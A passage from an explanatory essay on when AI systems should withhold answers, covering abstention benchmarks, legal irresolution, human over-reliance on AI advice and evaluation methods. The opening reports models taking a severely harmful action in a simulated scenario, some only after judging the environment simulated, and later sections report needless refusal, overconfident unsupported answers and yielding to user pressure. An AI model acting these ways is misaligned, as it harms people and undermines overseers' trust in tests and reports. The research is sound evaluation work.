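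Newer models seem better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't measure how often they would wrongly assume this.

### How AI advice affects people's own judgment

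A system that shows people a doubtful answer may also stop them from withholding judgment themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to AI advice. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

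In the first experiment, people withheld 36% of their answers without the AI and 6% with it. In a later one, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| Withheld, payment | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no payment | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, payment | 27% | 16% |

The payments made people consult the AI less, but not enough. These figures imply that paid participants lost about half a cent per question without the AI and about six cents with it. They would have broken even by declining every question.

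AI access also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured this, average confidence on a 100-point scale rose from 37.7 to 73.5 with payments and from 29.6 to 75.9 without them. When the advice appeared automatically, people almost stopped withholding answers. Without payments, they withheld 1% of their answers, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual assistant is good at film trivia has some reason to trust another one, much as the king of Siam had reason to trust his experience of water. The researchers found that several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments show that people can become less cautious when an AI gives them an answer. They don't show that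 this was unreasonable, or whether people's caution would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

The participants never saw an AI that abstained, so we don't know whether seeing one would have encouraged them to abstain too. Still, designers have good reason to be careful with low-confidence suggestions, particularly unrequested ones. One option is to let the user answer first and show the suggestion afterwards.

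### When the law gives no answer

A system may have to withhold an answer because no settled one exists. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, a July 2026 proposal, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga argue that legal AI should be able to report that the law leaves a question unresolved. They call this formal irresolution. More training data might fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it can't remove a conflict between two treaties. No further evidence would settle such a question, just as none would settle whether the cup on the border between blue and green is blue.

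Their example involves three treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect genetic material from sea life, partly in one country's waters and partly on the high seas, with the help of an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later uses the data to develop a product. Nanda and colleagues want the system to give three kinds of output:

1. A definite answer where the law is clear. For instance, the countries involved must give notice before anyone collects material on the high seas.
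2. A list of competing obligations where the law is contested. One treaty requires companies to share benefits with communities whose knowledge they use, but does not cover knowledge related to genetic resources from the high seas. Another covers the high seas but leaves its relationship to that requirement unclear.
3. A warning that the system may have missed something.

Some argue that a system that silently picks one reading hides a choice that people should make. This most harms small island states and Indigenous communities, which may not have lawyers who could spot the alternative reading.

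A system also needs warrant to report that the law is unresolved. In an earlier test of four language models on 15 legal questions, the best model found only 53% of the relevant provisions. A missed provision might settle an apparent conflict or create one where the law had seemed clear. The warning of incompleteness should therefore accompany the other two outputs, at least until the search improves. Nanda and colleagues suggest following cross-references between provisions to find some of the missing ones.

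"Unresolved" also leaves open what the company should do. It could share the benefits with the community anyway, which would be defensible on either reading. A judge must rule on the case, but can use the list of competing obligations to see what needs deciding.

### The cost of needless withholding

If the system calls settled law unresolved, small states, which the proposal is meant to protect, may have to pay for legal advice they don't need. And when every answer carries a warning, reviewers can't use the warnings to tell which answers deserve attention.

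Unnecessary checks waste the user's time even when they succeed. Suppose a system has 98% confidence in each of 100 answers, and the penalty for an error is 3 points. If it answers them all, it will score 92 on average. If it first asks the user to confirm each one, and each request loses 0.2 points for the user's time and annoyance, it will score 78 on average even if the user never makes a mistake. Declining every question would score 0.

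Sometimes silence is harmful. A hiker lost at dusk asks which of two paths leads to the road, and the system is 70% confident that it is the left one. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering scores −0.2 on average, so the system should normally withhold. But if the hiker can't ask anyone else, and a night outdoors would count as −0.5, she is better off with the answer, provided the system also tells her how unsure it is.

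Needless withholding is easy to overlook. A hiker the system sends down the wrong path will probably complain, but one who gets no answer may never learn that the system could have given her the right one.

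## Testing whether a system withholds for the right reasons

How often a system abstains doesn't show whether it abstains needlessly. It might decline 40 questions in 100 because it lacks evidence for the answers, or it might pick those 40 at random.

### Three systems and 100 questions

Suppose a test has 70 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones, and any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Three systems use the same language model, which would get 60 of the answerable questions right and 10 wrong if it had to answer them all.

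One system always answers. Another declines 40% of the questions at random. The third also declines 40 questions but discriminates between them: it declines 27 unanswerable ones, 7 that the model would have got wrong and 6 that it would have got right. On average, the results are:

| | Always answers | Abstains at random | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers | 60 | 36 | 54 |
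| Wrong answers | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| False abstention | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Unsupported commitment | 100% | 60% | 10% |

False abstention here is the share of the 60 questions within the model's ability that the system declined to answer. Unsupported commitment is the share of the 30 unanswerable questions that it answered, assuming the model's internal signals marked all 30 as unanswerable. Testers usually can't see those signals, so they count every answer to an unanswerable question as an unsupported commitment.

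Abstaining at random doesn't improve accuracy, but it can raise the score and so look like progress. If an error loses 3 points, the system that always answers scores −60 and the one that abstains at random scores −36. A system that declined every question would score 0, and only the discriminating system, with 36 points, scores higher than that.

### Error against coverage

The random and discriminating systems are easy to compare because they have the same coverage. When coverage differs, testers can rank the questions by each system's confidence, let it answer only the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and plot the share of wrong answers each time as a risk–coverage curve.

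In the example, every curve ends at 100% coverage and 40% error. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat at 40%. A perfect ranking would put the 60 right answers first, so the error would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then climb, reaching 25% at 80% coverage. The discriminating system falls between these, with 10% error at 60% coverage.

Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, while better information about which answers are right lowers the curve. The plot therefore helps distinguish a badly placed threshold, which a designer can fix quickly, from a poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much harder to fix.

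A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives only one point on such a plot. Moon compared models with other signals at that point. If a model declined 200 questions, Moon took the 200 questions with the lowest scores on another signal and counted how many correct answers were lost under each choice. The models' abstentions lost about 7 more correct answers per 100 than abstentions based on their own later verdicts on their answers. But they did no worse than abstentions based on asking the models beforehand whether they knew the answer. Moon warns that these comparisons are fragile, because they changed with the grading method and with the treatment of answers that varied between prompts.

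### AbstentionBench

To measure how well models recognise unanswerable questions, testers need a varied supply of them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 from 20 datasets and sorted them into six kinds:

1. Nobody knows the answer.
2. The question rests on a false premise.
3. The answer may have changed since the model's training.
4. The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
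5. The context lacks a necessary detail. For instance, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.
6. The user's intention is unclear.

They also made unanswerable versions of some mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The broad definition included replies that expressed uncertainty, pointed out a false premise or answered only part of the question. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If it misclassified abstentions and other replies at the same rate, a model that never abstained would seem to abstain 12% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

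The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Precision was generally high.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. Training for reasoning made recall worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. When they let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, it got more answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

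The reasoning models often expressed doubt while thinking but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Researchers found much the same unsupported commitment in the commit-abstain circuit.

The finding about reasoning may not apply to every model. It rests on two pairs of open models, and results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. The damage seems reversible. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. When Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem alone, its abstention rate on unanswerable graduate-level science questions from AbstentionBench nearly tripled, to 72.5%.

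### Models from 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Every question came in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both versions three times, at high reasoning effort.

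| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with the right answer removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
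| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

The number of abstentions alone is a misleading measure of care here, because Claude Sonnet 5 abstained more often than Claude Fable 5.1 but responded less to the missing answer. Only the changes for Fable 5.1 and Astra were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the left-hand column as false abstention, which is harsh on a model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer. Their figures imply that when the right answer was among the options, Astra was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered, while Terra, which always answered, was right on only about half. Many of Astra's abstentions may therefore have prevented errors. Astra was worse at noticing when the right answer was missing, and still chose a wrong option 26% of the time. On some of those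 questions, it probably picked the most plausible option even though it would have recognised the right answer if it had been there.

No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. The test also can't show whether the models would abstain without an explicit option to do so.

Robots face a similar problem when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pairs of images and instructions to test six leading models that interpret images. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Guessing is sometimes reasonable in ambiguous cases. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two clean cups on the table, either will usually do, but guessing between two bottles of pills is riskier.

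In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right minus wrong) was slightly lower, so slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. Those answers nearly break even if an error loses 1 point, but clearly lower the score if it loses 3.

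In July, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A test that scores only the final answer would count some of these as successes, because an unsure model is sometimes right.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses hallucinations using cases that users flagged. These cases are realistic, but they exclude errors that users didn't notice.

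The choice of measure can also change a model's rank. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the overall AA-Omniscience index and in accuracy, but 15th in avoiding hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. If one model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%. If another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60, its rate is 25%. Both make the same number of errors, but the first gives three times as many right answers.

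### Changing the wording but not the evidence

If a system withholds because of its evidence, a change in wording that adds no evidence should make little difference. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this on four open models. They began with questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory. They then asked each question again with passages that were merely on topic, passages that contained some of the evidence, or passages that contained the answer. They also varied what came before:

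- nothing
- the model's earlier wrong answer as a hedged guess
- the same answer stated confidently ("The answer is ...")
- a user who was certain of that answer and asked the model to confirm it

For each question, the passages stayed the same across these wordings. Averaged over all of them, three of the models abstained less as the evidence improved:

| Model | On-topic passages | Some of the evidence | Passages with the answer |
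|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

But wording mattered too. With passages that were merely on topic, a confident earlier answer cut Gemma's abstention by 31.9 percentage points. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions when nothing came before them. After the confident answer, it still abstained on 190 of these and repeated its own earlier mistake on 160.

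Gemma's earlier answer was an unsupported guess, so relying on it means counting the same guess twice. A defender of Gemma could say that a confident answer is evidence, since a person who states something flatly often has grounds for it, and Locke thought testimony should affect assent. But Gemma had no such grounds for this answer. A designer could prevent the double counting by recording which earlier answers had sources.

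An insisting user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, raising its abstention by 41.3 points with the same kind of passages. Qwen3.5's rose by 21.1 points, while Gemma's barely changed. These increases may not be a fault. The insisting turn changes the speaker and the wording, and also asks the model to confirm a claim. If the model replies that it can't, the scoring counts this as abstention, although it may be the best reply. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the request for confirmation from that of the user's pressure.

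The insisting user also affected gpt-oss when the passages contained the answer. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. It should have corrected the user in these cases, because it had enough evidence.

An agent can also fail to finish after it has the evidence it needs. In a separate experiment, the researchers let Nemotron search for itself but gave it the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing. The user got no answer, as with an abstention, but these runs were not abstentions because Nemotron never reported being unable to answer.

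A statement about stakes, on the other hand, should affect a system's decisions. If a system declines a question at one confidence threshold, it should also decline it at any higher one. Yet when Moon raised the stated threshold, individual models broke this rule on up to 40% of their questions. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. Even then, they scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that responded gradually would also score below 1, but these models barely responded.

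### Changing the names in the evidence

A correct answer may agree with the evidence without being based on it. Ingrid's belief that the neighbourhood is dangerous, for example, was based on seeing a black cat. Similarly, a model given an article about Procter & Gamble and asked who runs the company may ignore the article and recall the name from its training.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, test for this by changing the names:

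1. Find the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and the passages.
2. Replace each one with an invented name of the same type, and use it consistently. The chief executive might become "Elian Voss".
3. Ask the model the altered question.
4. Translate its answer back into the original names and compare it with its original answer.
5. Do this for three sets of names. Give the original answer if the share of matches is at least 0.60, which here means two out of three, and otherwise abstain.

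If the article names the chief executive, a model that relies on the article should now answer "Elian Voss", which translates back into the real name. If the article discusses only the company's products, the model can no longer use what it learned in training about Procter & Gamble. Its answers will probably stop matching, and the system will abstain.

This test, unlike semantic entropy, can catch an unsupported answer that a model repeats every time, because the answer has to change in the right way to pass.

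With GPT-5.1, the renaming method abstained on 70.1% of the questions in FaithEval, a test with inadequate or misleading passages, compared with 5.1% when the researchers simply asked the model. A rival method that estimates whether the passages are sufficient abstained on 70.7%, but it also abstained on 14.3% of HotpotQA questions and 49.6% of MIRAGE questions. The renaming method abstained on at most 0.5% of the questions in each of those two tests and was more accurate, so it was much better at abstaining only when it should.

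The method can't show that an answer is true, since a model that faithfully follows a false article will pass. It also seems weaker for yes-or-no questions, because "yes" has no name to translate and a model that always answers yes would pass in every version. Nguyen and colleagues say their method works best for questions about identifiable people, places and organisations.

### Stopping reasoning that is getting nowhere

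A reasoning model can waste thousands of tokens on an unanswerable question before it invents an answer. Training on the payphone problem cut Qwen3-4B's average output per unanswerable question from 4,524 tokens to 2,117.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, detect such cases from the model's written reasoning. They compared reasoning about complete mathematics problems with reasoning about versions with information missing, and found 102 phrases typical of difficulty, such as "impossible to determine". Their program counts these phrases every 250 tokens and can stop the model in two ways.

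One rule asks whether the phrases are arriving unusually fast. It uses

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

where N is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases when the model works on complete problems. Suppose both are 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens we would expect 10 phrases. If there are 18, then Z = 8/3.16, or about 2.53. With a false alarm rate of 5% spread over eight checks, the cut-off is about 2.49, so the program stops the model. This rule is approximate because it treats the gaps as independent.

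The other rule uses conformal prediction, like the abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. For each of a set of complete problems, the program records the highest density of these phrases at any check. With 99 problems and a 5% limit, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest of these values. The chance of stopping the model on a new complete problem is then at most 5%, provided the problem comes from the same pool. The designer needs no examples of unanswerable questions at this stage, which is useful because users can pose questions badly in countless ways.

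Once the program stops the model, the system can abstain or ask the user for the missing information. Xie and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models and report gains in efficiency and reliability, especially in mathematics. The program reads only text, so it also works with models whose internal calculations are hidden, as long as the provider shows the models' reasoning.

But the method can catch only doubts that the model expresses, so it will miss confident mistakes. It might also stop a model that correctly answers a question by explaining why a quantity is "impossible to determine".

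### A checklist

These four tests check whether a system follows the norms for suspending judgment. Testers should report coverage and accuracy on answered questions alongside each test, so that a system can't pass by declining every question.

1. **Does withholding track the evidence?** Remove the passage that contains the answer, and abstention should rise. Change the names in the passage, and the answer should change to match.
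2. **Does it respond to stated stakes?** Raise the penalty for errors, and the system should decline more questions. It should not start answering any that it declined before.
3. **Does it ignore mere wording?** Paraphrase the question or add an unsupported guess, and the decision should stay the same. Keep the request itself fixed, because "give me your best guess" and "please confirm this" are reasons to reply differently.
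4. **Does it end when evidence arrives?** Give the decisive passage to a system that has just abstained, and it should answer without continuing to search.
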